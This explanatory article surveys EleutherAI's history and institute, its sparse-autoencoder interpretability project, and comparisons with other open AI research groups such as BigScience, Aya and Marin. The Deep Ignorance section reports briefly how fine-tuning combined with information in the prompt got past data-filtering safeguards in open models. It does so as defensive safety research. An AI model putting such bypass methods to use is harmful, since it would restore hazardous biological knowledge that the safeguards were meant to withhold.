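In March 2023, EleutherAI announced that it was forming a non-profit research institute, explaining that most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week. More than twenty regular contributors were working on research full-time. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit would run the institute, with Leahy and the computer scientist Colin Raffel on its board.

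Donations and grants would pay for the work. The backers included Stability AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the journalist Kyle Wiggers questioned whether such companies might influence the research. EleutherAI had already depended on companies for processors when it was a volunteer group, but as an institute it also needed money for salaries.

EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers couldn't otherwise get them. Now that others were releasing such models, The Decoder reported, the institute would shift its focus to interpretability, alignment, ethics and testing. It continued to train models when a research question required them.

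### The groups that left

Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in March 2022 with three founders and five employees and grew to 18 full-time staff by early 2023. It studied the internal workings of language models and hosted training programmes for new alignment researchers. Conjecture differed from EleutherAI in pay and in its attitude to openness. EleutherAI's retrospective joked that Leahy wanted employees he could legally oblige not to share dangerous information.

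CarperAI grew out of research that one member, Louis Castricato, did in a single channel. He wanted to make open tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train a model. He began building the group in spring 2022, after OpenAI used the method in its InstructGPT models. By early 2023, it had 13 full-time members and more than 40 volunteers, and had released two software libraries, trlX and OpenELM. Phang and colleagues called CarperAI a laboratory within EleutherAI, but the 2023 announcement listed it among the groups that had left.

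Tanishq Abraham started MedARC to apply large AI models to medicine. OpenBioML also worked in the life sciences, but it began as a channel on EleutherAI's Discord. In January 2021, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide started to reproduce AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Their #alphafold channel attracted biologists and chemists, and by June the group was large enough to move to its own server. That server became OpenBioML, and by 2023 it had grown into a meeting place for biologists and open-source AI developers.

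A channel could become an organisation, much as EleutherAI itself had outgrown Presser's server. The new organisation's founders already had collaborators and some results before they needed an office or a budget. EleutherAI lost some of its most active people each time this happened, although a few, including Gao and Crowson, continued to talk or work with its members.

### EleutherAI in 2025 and 2026

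An anti-piracy organisation had Books3, part of the Pile, taken offline in 2023. In July 2024, *Proof News* and *Wired* reported that the Pile also included subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos, and some of the videos' creators accused AI developers of theft.

In June 2025, EleutherAI and a large group of collaborators released Common Pile v0.1, a dataset made only from works whose licences allow their use for training. They also trained two models on it. That year EleutherAI also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on removing dangerous knowledge from training data without making the resulting model worse at other tasks.

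As of December 2026, EleutherAI's website lists 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than the twenty-odd people who worked there full-time in 2023, and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. EleutherAI reports more than 200 papers and 100 million model downloads since it began. It also runs the Summer of Open AI Research, an annual programme of mentored projects, and helped found the EvalEval Coalition with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh.

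The group still discusses research and coordinates its projects mainly in the public Discord server, where it makes little distinction between employees and volunteers. In 2020, Golding could join from Reddit and start processing data, but EleutherAI now asks beginners who want to learn about AI research to mostly observe.

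## How were interpretability and alignment projects run in public channels?

Interpretability experiments need far less compute than training a large model, so someone who reads an idea in a channel can test it the same evening. A typical run in one of EleutherAI's best-known interpretability projects took less than an hour on a single GPU.

Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey published "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" in 2023. They discussed the project in EleutherAI's Discord server and posted code and unfinished results elsewhere as they worked, so outsiders can still follow much of its history.

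### One neuron with several meanings

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small EleutherAI model, each list has 512 numbers. To find out what the model has detected, a researcher can pick one of these numbers, often called a neuron, and look for text that makes it large.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a common problem with this approach, which is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both apostrophes and the names of rivers, for example, a high value doesn't show which one the model has found.

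One possible cause is superposition. A model may need to represent more features than there are numbers in the list, so it gives each feature a direction, which is a pattern spread across many of the numbers. A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles, so any extra features have to overlap. The overlap does little harm if few features are active at once, and few pieces of text combine apostrophes, rivers and court cases. If this is what models do, researchers should look for these directions instead of trying to interpret single neurons.

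### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

Cunningham and colleagues searched for the directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, it calculates

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

M is the dictionary, and each of its rows is one feature's direction. The first line compares x with every direction, adds an adjustable offset b and replaces any negative result with zero. The result, c, records how active each feature is. The second line multiplies each direction by its feature's activity and adds the results to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x.

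Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when x̂ differs from x. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant, α, times the sum of all the features' activities. With no penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every word, and nobody could make sense of them. If the penalty is too high, it uses too few features and loses information.

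The autoencoder could also have lowered the penalty without using fewer features, by making the directions longer and the activities smaller. The team prevented this by fixing the length of every direction.

In the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many features as the layer had numbers, which meant 1,024 features for Pythia-70M. After the text "Dave's", for example, a good reconstruction might use one feature for apostrophes and another for first names, and leave the other 1,022 at zero.

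To train the autoencoders, the team ran Pythia models on text from the Pile and saved between 5 and 50 million lists of activations. EleutherAI had provided the models, the text and the Discord server.

### What the autoencoders found

The team needed a way to judge thousands of features without reading examples of each. They used an OpenAI method that gives GPT-4 pieces of text that strongly activate a feature and has it write an explanation, such as "legal terms". GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity in ten other pieces of text, five that strongly activate it and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the explanation was useless.

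Individual scores varied widely. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11.

The team compared the average score of 150 autoencoder features with the scores of four alternatives. Two were the layer's original numbers and randomly chosen directions. The others were standard statistical methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent sources. The autoencoder's features were much easier to explain in the early layers, but this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last of the six. ICA was the strongest alternative, even though the team ran it on less data because it was so slow.

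The researchers ran a second test, on the larger Pythia-410M, to check whether the features affected the model's predictions. They used sentences in which, for example, Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone. The model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. They replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa", recorded the features' activity, and copied the values of selected features into a run on the original sentence. They needed to change fewer features than with PCA to move the predictions towards "Vanessa".

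They also examined some features by hand. When they removed one that responded to apostrophes, the model's prediction of a following "s", as in "let's", fell more than any other.

The autoencoders still lost a lot of information. When the team replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. In some other parts of the network, many dictionary features never activated.

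### From an interim report to a paper

The idea of using sparse autoencoders this way came from Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, the company that Leahy and Black had left EleutherAI to run. In 2022, the three published an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could check whether an autoencoder found the right ones. It did, slightly to their surprise, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. Their results from a small language model were much less clear. They published early so that others could work on the problem at the same time.

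Conjecture had not released the code for its artificial-data experiments. In mid-2023, the group that would later write the paper repeated them and put its own code on GitHub. In a post titled *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the group invited anyone working on similar things to get in touch. Sharkey, who had left Conjecture, answered the group's questions and later became a co-author. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also repeated the experiments.

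That summer, Cunningham posted the first comparison with other methods in *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* and invited readers to "our thread in the EleutherAI discord". The post included the disappointing result that, in one part of the model, the autoencoder's features scored no better on average than the original numbers.

Cunningham traced this to the scoring method. Some of the original numbers stayed high throughout any passage full of figures. An explanation like "numeric values" scored well because it could tell such a passage from random text, even though it couldn't predict which words within the passage would activate the number most. When Cunningham scored the strong examples and the random ones separately, the autoencoder's features scored higher on both.

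The post also reported that the original numbers in this part of the model were much easier to explain than random directions, but the paper found no difference between them. A reader who relied on the post would have been misled on this point, although Cunningham had called its results preliminary.

After about four months of work, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart published a list of unfinished research ideas on the Alignment Forum. They said the team was discussing the work in EleutherAI's #unsupervised-interp channel and invited researchers to message Riggs on Discord. One reader replied that they would love to get involved and would get in touch through the channel. Another asked whether the team would release trained autoencoders for open models and learned that some were already online.

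The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations the following year, with a different author order from the first version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

### What the channel contributed

| What the project needed | Who or what provided it |
|---|---|
| The original idea and first test | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at Conjecture |
| GPUs | CoreWeave, through EleutherAI |
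| Use of GPT-4 to explain features | Free credits from OpenAI |
| Time to do the research | Grants to Riggs and Huben, and the MATS training programme for Cunningham |
| A place for discussion and new collaborators | EleutherAI's Discord |
| A lasting record | Forum posts, GitHub and the paper |

The team talked in the channel and interested strangers could find them there, but it didn't pay for anyone's time. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Riggs and Open Philanthropy supported Huben. Both organizations fund work on AI safety. According to the acknowledgements, MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, "greatly helped" Cunningham.

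The channel's effect on the quality of the research is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Biderman, Gao and Curtis Huebner of EleutherAI for comments on drafts, but also thanked people at OpenAI and elsewhere. The acknowledgements don't separate advice given in the channel from private conversations. The team might have received the same comments by email, but may have needed to join the community to use EleutherAI's GPUs.

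The forum posts let anyone read about Cunningham's disappointing result and its explanation without a Discord account or hours of scrolling through the channel. Apache asks roughly the same of its developers when they talk in chat, though no rule required it of this team.

### What later studies found

Sparse autoencoders became a popular research method, but their limits became clearer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders produced similarly interpretable features for trained models and for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. So a feature with a good explanation is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

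*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. Designs that reconstructed activations better with the same number of active features were not reliably better at practical tasks, and simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of them. The sparsity penalty can also cause errors. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" might miss 5% of them because other features activate on those words instead.

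Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They concluded that a feature can be useful for changing a model's behaviour even if researchers have misunderstood its role. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, direct edits to the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for edits to autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues still considered the features useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know in advance what to look for.

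EleutherAI kept working on the method and built an open tool for explaining features. It estimated that explaining 1.5 million features in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### EleutherAI's alignment discussions

EleutherAI was discussing AI safety long before the autoencoder project. In its 2021 retrospective, the group wrote that safety had always been a main reason for its work. It argued that companies have an incentive to play down the risks of their models, so independent researchers need large models of their own to study.

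EleutherAI's server had a section for technical alignment, where members discussed new papers and ran reading groups for beginners. Phang and colleagues also described an alignment reading group whose curriculum was adapted from a Cambridge course on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Reading groups and alignment discussions were among the few regular events that EleutherAI held by voice. Voice calls, unlike text channels, leave nothing to search unless someone records them or takes notes.

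Some of the text discussions led to write-ups. A member posted "Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling" on the Alignment Forum, and EleutherAI called the post its first contribution to the wider alignment community. It summarised many of the ideas about larger models that members had developed during the server's first year. EleutherAI later published a series of blog posts on alignment, and Phang and colleagues wrote that most of the material came from discussions in the server.

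The discussions also interested people who had joined for other reasons. Shivanshu Purohit joined out of curiosity about the attempt to copy GPT-3, and said the server made him think seriously about AI safety for the first time. Less than two years later, he was one of the three people chosen to run EleutherAI's institute. This is one person's account, and EleutherAI did not measure how many other members' interests changed.

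### Deep Ignorance

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain it for harmful purposes, and nobody can recall the copies. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested a way to reduce this risk. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data so that a model would never learn the dangerous material.

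The researchers used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. A program then flagged training documents that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the main training documents were not flagged. In the stricter version, the researchers deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, they used a second, more thorough program to decide which flagged documents to remove from the final stage of training.

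The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics but about as well on everything else. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

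A filtered model could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt. A second safeguard helped, but no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on artificial documents, which did not work well.

They released the code, the models and the training data. One exception was the collection of biology documents used to build the list of terms, which belongs to another group and is available only to researchers who apply. Anyone with enough compute can therefore check most of the work.

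It is less clear how much of the project outsiders could see while it was under way. EleutherAI coordinates most of its projects in its public server, but this is weak evidence about a project it shared with a government institute. Releasing everything at the end also differs from what Cunningham's team did, which was to share a puzzling result months before the paper and invite readers to discuss it.

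### Servers for interpretability

EleutherAI's server did not suit everyone who wanted to work on interpretability. In 2023, *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* announced a smaller one. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, how a network calculates its answers. Many people had applied to study it at AI Safety Camp, a programme that organises research teams, and 46 had picked the same project as their first choice. The server's founder wanted those who missed out to form their own teams, and opened the channel #algorithm-distillation-project for the first team.

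A reader asked the organisers of a new server why they didn't use EleutherAI's interpretability channels, since that server had more than 22,000 members. The organisers answered that EleutherAI's server was good for keeping up with AI safety, but that small projects weren't happening there and it discouraged beginners' questions, which the new server would welcome. One organiser would consider the new server a success if it produced a few extra projects, even if the teams then left for private servers and it became inactive.

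The server's most regular activity was a weekly reading group. According to its invitation, *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group*, the organisers shortlisted four or five papers each week and members voted for one. The group also invited papers' authors to answer questions, and its website offers recordings to people who missed a session.

Three years after the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord server opened, it had more than 3,000 members, but most of them only read messages. Victor, who created the server, and Burny acknowledged in *Mechanistic Interpretability Discord Events and Research* that it had "never been very active" for its size. They thought that keeping research going there might take two salaries, and asked for between $100,000 and $180,000 to run events and projects full-time for a year. They warned that people might still not want to use the server.

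The Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack grew around TransformerLens, a program for examining and changing a model's activations. Neel Nanda created the program after leaving Anthropic and finding that independent researchers had few good tools. Its introductory page includes an invite link to the Slack.

The TransformerLens project asks users to report bugs and request features on GitHub, after checking for an existing answer there. It recommends Slack for longer discussions, such as asking a maintainer about a major addition to the code, and for sharing projects. SAELens, a related project for training sparse autoencoders, directs users to the same Slack workspace for help. MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub* lists the workspace as a place to find collaborators, so people who join for technical help may also meet future research partners there.

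## What changes when a server is invite-only, run by a company or tied to a code repository?

EleutherAI used one open Discord server for nearly everything, including recruiting, planning experiments and keeping a record of discussions. Other groups divided up these jobs. BigScience held its conversations in a closed Slack workspace, and a company's staff organised the work on Aya. Marin keeps its experiments in a public code repository and uses Discord for questions and planning.

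BigScience was a year-long research workshop that Hugging Face coordinated with support from the French government. In 2022 it released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that can write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Until 2023, LAION ran OpenAssistant, in which thousands of volunteers wrote and rated conversations to train an open alternative to ChatGPT. Aya came from Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere, and covered 101 languages. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024 to build language models entirely in public. GPU MODE is a Discord community for people who write fast programs for GPUs.

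For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including BigScience, Aya and EleutherAI. Much of what follows about who ran these projects comes from their study.

| Group | Who can join | Who decides | Who controls the processors | What outsiders can read | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
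| BigScience | People who accept an invitation | Working groups, but Hugging Face has the last word | Hugging Face, through a French public supercomputer | The released model, code and papers | BLOOM |
| LAION | Anyone, but not in every thread or server | LAION's researchers | Outside sponsors | The public channels, after joining | Image datasets, OpenAssistant |
| Aya | Volunteers, from school students to professors | Cohere for AI sets the pace, and volunteers lead parts of the work | Cohere for AI | The released models and data | Models and data for 101 languages |
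| Marin | Anyone | Reviewers on GitHub | Marin's staff, using donated processors | Plans, code, data, results and training logs | Models with 8 to 67 billion parameters, and a larger one in training |
| GPU MODE | Anyone | A bot that times programs | The organisers | The rankings | Fast GPU programs |

### Getting in

BigScience was invite-only, but it grew to more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations. Its organisers first sent 200 to 300 personal invitations and then made an open call. One organiser told Linåker and colleagues that they looked for people outside their own network, for example by asking who in South America might want to take part. EleutherAI's open server admitted anyone who heard about it, but those people probably already followed AI research.

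BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, took BigScience as its model and put its entry rules in writing. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) lists two conditions: a professional research background and time to commit to the project. BigCode generally expected applicants to work for a university, company or other research organisation. Laurence Golding, the web developer who helped EleutherAI build the Pile, might not have qualified. By May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants, including guest experts who had joined particular discussions without formally applying.

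Aya mostly needed people who knew a language well. Someone who speaks a language with little text online can write and correct examples without knowing how to train a model. More than 3,000 people contributed. One organiser told Linåker and colleagues that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen because they had seen their languages left out of language models.

Cohere for AI often held the same meeting in four time zones and used its Discord server to coordinate and share material between meetings. But the volunteers who led work on individual languages preferred other services, including WhatsApp, so even a complete copy of the Discord server would probably leave out some of the discussion.

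### Who has the last word?

BigScience divided its volunteers into working groups on subjects such as data and modelling. Most of Hugging Face's employees also took part, and between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the administrators of Jean Zay, the supercomputer that trained BLOOM, and the company's chief scientific officer could make the final decision.

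A developer from EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience was "done by committee", which took a lot of time and led to compromises. The developer came from a group that worked very differently, but BigScience's thousand people had one supercomputer and had to agree on a single design for BLOOM, while EleutherAI's members could start several small projects at once and let the weaker ones lapse.

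Under BigCode's written rules, participants who disagreed first tried to settle the matter among themselves, then took it to the leader of their working group. The steering committee, led by one person from each company, broke ties as a last resort. Participants could propose a new working group, but the committee had to approve it. BigCode had 48 Slack channels by May 2023, including 25 for task forces and three for the steering committee. Hughes and colleagues published the rules, so volunteers could find out how much say they would have before they committed their time.

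EleutherAI's staff keep the final say over its main training and testing libraries, because a careless change could break the work of the many people who use them. Members who want to try something new can organise it themselves in a Discord channel. If someone suggests a good project but no employee has time to run it, the staff may ask that person to take charge.

The SpeakLeash Foundation, which builds Polish language models, divides the work in a similar way. Its founders make the important decisions about training, and one of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that it would be "very unoptimized" to involve 300 people in that part. Members have instead built tools for collecting data and given more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text. The foundation's Discord server has more than 3,500 passive members and about 100 active ones.

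It can be hard to say whether a company runs a project. Linåker and colleagues describe Aya as sponsored by a non-profit in one passage and by a company in another. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Cohere for AI was the company's own non-profit. Its staff called themselves "initiators" and said that the community had built Aya. Volunteers could choose how much to do and whether to lead, but the staff set the deadlines.

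In GPU MODE's Discord server, members send code to a bot that runs it on a GPU and reports how long it took, so nobody has to judge whose program is fastest. The bot also has to check the answers, because a program that skips the calculation will finish very quickly. A stranger's program gets the same test as a famous engineer's, and neither person needs to own the GPU. This works because everyone agrees on what counts as better, whereas a bot could not have decided which 46 languages BigScience should include.

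### What outsiders could see

BigScience's members used GitHub, Google Drive and the note-taking service Notion as well as Slack. One working group discussed whether to build a model that only predicts text from left to right or one that first processes a whole passage and then generates a reply. Someone who heard about BLOOM after its release could read the published papers, but not the Slack messages in which members argued about such choices.

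LAION had a mixture of public channels, private threads and a second, private server, which could mislead visitors because they would have had no easy way to tell how much they weren't seeing. Anyone who tried to enter BigScience's Slack, by contrast, knew at once that it was closed. This description of LAION comes from Phang and colleagues, who were contrasting it with their own group, so LAION's members might have described it differently.

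Outsiders usually saw more of a project and did more of the work after its release. Linåker and colleagues found that a small team normally designed and trained the model, with relatively little outside help in post-training, when developers teach a model that can continue text to follow instructions or solve problems. Hugging Face, for example, gave unfinished versions of its SmolLM model to selected startups for testing. Once developers released a model's weights, many more people adapted it to other languages, tested it and reported problems.

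Openness also depended on the type of work. Linåker and colleagues looked separately at models, data, software, evaluation, compute and non-technical jobs such as documentation. Evaluation is fairly easy to share, since a Javanese speaker can write test questions in Javanese without working on the training software. Compute is much harder to share, because the owner of an expensive cluster can't give every stranger access.

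Eric Raymond's book contrasts a "cathedral" that a small group builds in private with a "bazaar" where anyone can take part. Phang and colleagues quoted the book in their comparison with Linux. Linåker and colleagues concluded that language-model projects are generally cathedrals before release and become more like bazaars afterwards. EleutherAI's comparison with Linux therefore fits the period after a model's release better than its training.

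Linåker and colleagues mostly chose well-known, successful projects. They started with the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria, found no community-run projects among them, and added some they already knew about. They also interviewed developers rather than ordinary volunteers, and developers may remember their projects as more welcoming than they were. The study is good evidence that the different arrangements exist, but not of how common each one is.

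Marin came too late for the study. Its developers publish the stages that most of the other teams kept to themselves.

### How Marin records an experiment

In *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) called Marin an "open lab" because it shares its experiments, settings and training logs as well as the finished model. Marin's contributor guidelines set out how an experiment should proceed.

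1. The researcher opens an issue, a numbered discussion page on GitHub. It describes what the researcher will change, how large the models will be and how to measure the result. It also includes a goal or a prediction. For example, a researcher comparing three optimizers, which are methods of adjusting a model's weights, might predict that the first will be fastest.
2. The researcher writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can review. The researcher also runs a tiny version of the experiment on a local GPU and estimates the cost of the full one.
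3. Reviewers look at the code and the result of the small test. If they approve, the full experiment can go ahead.
4. The researcher adds the results and analysis to the original issue, along with a link to the graphs.

Scientists call the first step preregistration. People who have already seen a result can easily convince themselves that they expected it, and a dated prediction makes that harder. In the review, somebody checks the code before the expensive part begins.

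The guidelines also ask people to comment as their thinking changes and to finish with a short summary. If Ana, from the invented example, had worked this way, the issue would contain her strange graph, the two wrong explanations and Wen's test. It would also include Jonas's suggestion under his username, if he had made it on GitHub or somebody had copied it from the chat.

*Training Marin 32B* (2025), an article that Marin's team wrote for Google's blog, describes the team's work on a model with 32 billion parameters in 2025. After about 70,000 training steps, the loss began to jump persistently. The team tried limiting the size of each adjustment, skipping bad steps, rebuilding the optimizer's stored information and switching to another optimizer, but none of this helped. The jumps stopped only after the team changed the network itself by adding QK-norm, which keeps some of its internal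 numbers from growing too large.

The final stage of training then went wrong because of a contaminated mathematics dataset and a fault in how the software shuffled the data. The team fixed both and repeated the stage. Marin also published its failures, which a short paper might have left out, so another team with the same jumps in its loss could skip several remedies that had failed.

Most days, only one person was looking after this run. Marin could still keep a detailed record because its software automatically logs the settings, code versions, datasets and measurements, but a person has to write down the reasons for decisions such as trying QK-norm.

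The team has since published predictions for much larger runs. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the loss of a 129-billion-parameter model came within 1% of the figure the team had registered in advance. In August 2026, Marin began training a 535-billion-parameter model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token. The team predicted its performance from runs 300 times smaller and posted the prediction on GitHub, so anyone can compare it with the result. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the main training was due to finish on 1 December 2026.

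Even a public record can be too large to read. While post-training Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model, the team made more than 100 versions and needed a map to keep track of them. Feuer (2026) explains in *Post-Training in the Open* that the history of the version released in October 2026 involves 14 models and four training methods, and that most of the versions got worse on at least some tests. Open Athena, the non-profit that now runs Marin, suggests that newcomers start with a program that answers questions about the project's records.

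Some of the record is still in chat. Feuer writes that the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public "on GitHub and Discord", so a reader who only looks at GitHub may miss some of it. Marin's guidelines describe what people should do, so they don't show how often researchers copy a decision from Discord into a GitHub issue.

### Why so few outsiders contributed to Marin

Marin invites anyone who shares its aims to join and try out a new dataset, training method or test. Yet it had been running for about two years when it released Snowball, which Feuer reports was the first release to include substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena.

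Feuer names three of these researchers. Harshit Varma, of the University of California, Berkeley, made a version of Snowball that was better at command-line tasks. Marianna Nezhurina, of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, taught the model to correct its mistakes. Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, worked on the software for reinforcement learning and developed a version for coding.

All three worked on post-training, where Linåker and colleagues had found little outside collaboration. Their contributions suggest that outsiders can help at this stage if a project publishes its tools and unfinished experiments, though there were only three of them and all already worked at research institutions.

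Outsiders may have done little before then because the work is so specialised. EleutherAI has had the same problem with GPT-NeoX, its training software. A developer there told Linåker and colleagues that outside contributions were rare and came from people who used the software professionally. Aya could attract thousands of volunteers because its organisers had divided much of the work into small tasks that didn't require specialist knowledge.

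Marin's volunteers also depend on compute provided by others. Google lent the chips for the early models, and the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated compute for the 535-billion-parameter run. Anyone can propose an experiment, but a large one needs a reviewer's approval and time on Marin's machines.

Since joining Open Athena in 2025, Marin has grown from one full-time worker to ten, and Open Athena employs all the full-time engineers. Hall wrote that the project had reached the limits of what one person could do with borrowed equipment. EleutherAI's volunteers came to a similar conclusion before forming their institute.

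### Was EleutherAI the only laboratory working in public?

Phang and colleagues called EleutherAI the only major research laboratory, to their knowledge, that worked "primarily in the public eye". The claim was defensible in 2022 because BigScience and LAION both did much of their work in private.

The claim also depended on what counted as a laboratory. Phang and colleagues excluded ML Collective, a group that trains and connects researchers, because they considered it more of a meeting place than a laboratory. Parts of EleutherAI's server could also have been called a meeting place, since many members there talked about research but never joined a project.

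Phang and colleagues mainly compared how much outsiders could see. BigScience would have ranked higher on the number of people who took part, with more than 1,000 contributors. EleutherAI's papers on the Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B had 12 and 17 authors, although some people who helped may not have been listed as authors.

By 2026 EleutherAI was no longer the only group doing AI research in the open. Anyone can read Marin's plans, code and failed experiments on GitHub without an account, but reading EleutherAI's discussions requires a Discord account. Marin also built a web page for following its latest training run and, unlike EleutherAI with GPT-NeoX-20B, told people where to find it.

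EleutherAI was better than Marin at turning readers into researchers, at least in its first two years. Golding and Eric Hallahan, for example, both contributed within months of joining. The type of work may explain some of the difference. In 2020 a newcomer could help collect text for a dataset that barely existed, but someone who joins Marin now has to improve a system that ten people work on full-time.

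## What are the Slack workspaces of AI safety training programmes for?

AI safety training programmes usually choose the project and the people before expecting the team to find somewhere to talk, whereas EleutherAI let people into its server and left them to find a project. A project typically lasts about three months. Some programmes also have a wider workspace where past participants can look for jobs, advice or new collaborators.

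The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) and AI Safety Camp run remote projects for people who may be studying or working elsewhere. BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety, and ARENA trains machine learning engineers in person. MATS, which has groups in London and Berkeley and some remote participants, helped Hoagy Cunningham during the sparse autoencoder project.

### What the programmes publish about their chat

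SPAR expects mentors to hold a weekly team meeting, meet each participant individually every week or two, and keep a list of who is doing what. Between meetings, a team can use Slack, Discord, Signal, WhatsApp or anything else its mentor prefers. SPAR also has a shared Slack workspace, where it asks people to be kind and to avoid advertisements and excessive self-promotion. Because teams can talk elsewhere, this workspace may contain very little of their research.

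AI Safety Camp has a similar routine. In *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, it asked team members to work at least five hours a week, including a weekly meeting and regular communication between meetings. It does not name a chat service in its call for people to lead projects in 2026.

BlueDot uses Slack mainly to keep people in touch after a course. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, its course website, the workspace has hundreds of members, who can start discussions, read old ones and hear about jobs. A separate directory lists current and past participants who have agreed to let other members contact them.

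There is less evidence about MATS. Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, mentions mentoring "via Slack or direct communication", which is weak evidence of how MATS mentors work. ARENA participants can talk in person at the office. In *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI*, a former contractor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes developing a research idea at ARENA by explaining it to other participants. A researcher in the same building then spent a weekend helping to build a first version.

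Some programmes in other fields publish more detail. Each project on Neocortex, an AI computing system at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, has a private Slack channel. Neocortex's *Slack channel usage and etiquette* explains that the channel's name combines a letter for the cohort, a project number and the lead researcher's surname. Support staff are in the channel too, so the team can ask for help there. *Guide Slack*, from the UK's Software Sustainability Institute, describes a mentoring workspace that people join through a private link sent by email. Past participants can also be members.

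### A SPAR project from application to paper

SPAR mentors propose projects, interview applicants and choose whom to accept. They can also cancel a project if they find nobody suitable. For summer 2024, SPAR took participant applications between 29 April and 25 May. Projects began on 14 June and, according to *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* (Lauren M, 2024), the round ended on 10 September.

Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, supervised a team of four that summer: Daniel Balcells, Benjamin Lerner, Michael Oesterle and Ediz Ucar. All four gave their affiliation as "Independent".

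In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how a model's features change from one layer to the next. Researchers normally train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, so if they find a feature for "panic" in two layers, they don't know how the two are related. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues looked for features in neighbouring layers that were active on the same tokens.

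They used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. With 24,576 features in each layer, they had more than six billion pairs to compare. They ran 10 million tokens from the Pile through the model and counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its highest recorded value. For a feature u in one layer and a feature d in the next, three of their measures were:

Jaccard similarity = tokens where both are active ÷ tokens where at least one is active

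Necessity = tokens where both are active ÷ tokens where d is active

Sufficiency = tokens where both are active ÷ tokens where u is active

Suppose u is active on 100 tokens and d on 50 of the same tokens. The necessity is 1, because d is never active without u, but the sufficiency and the Jaccard similarity are both 0.5. The fourth measure was Pearson correlation, which also accounts for how strongly each feature is active.

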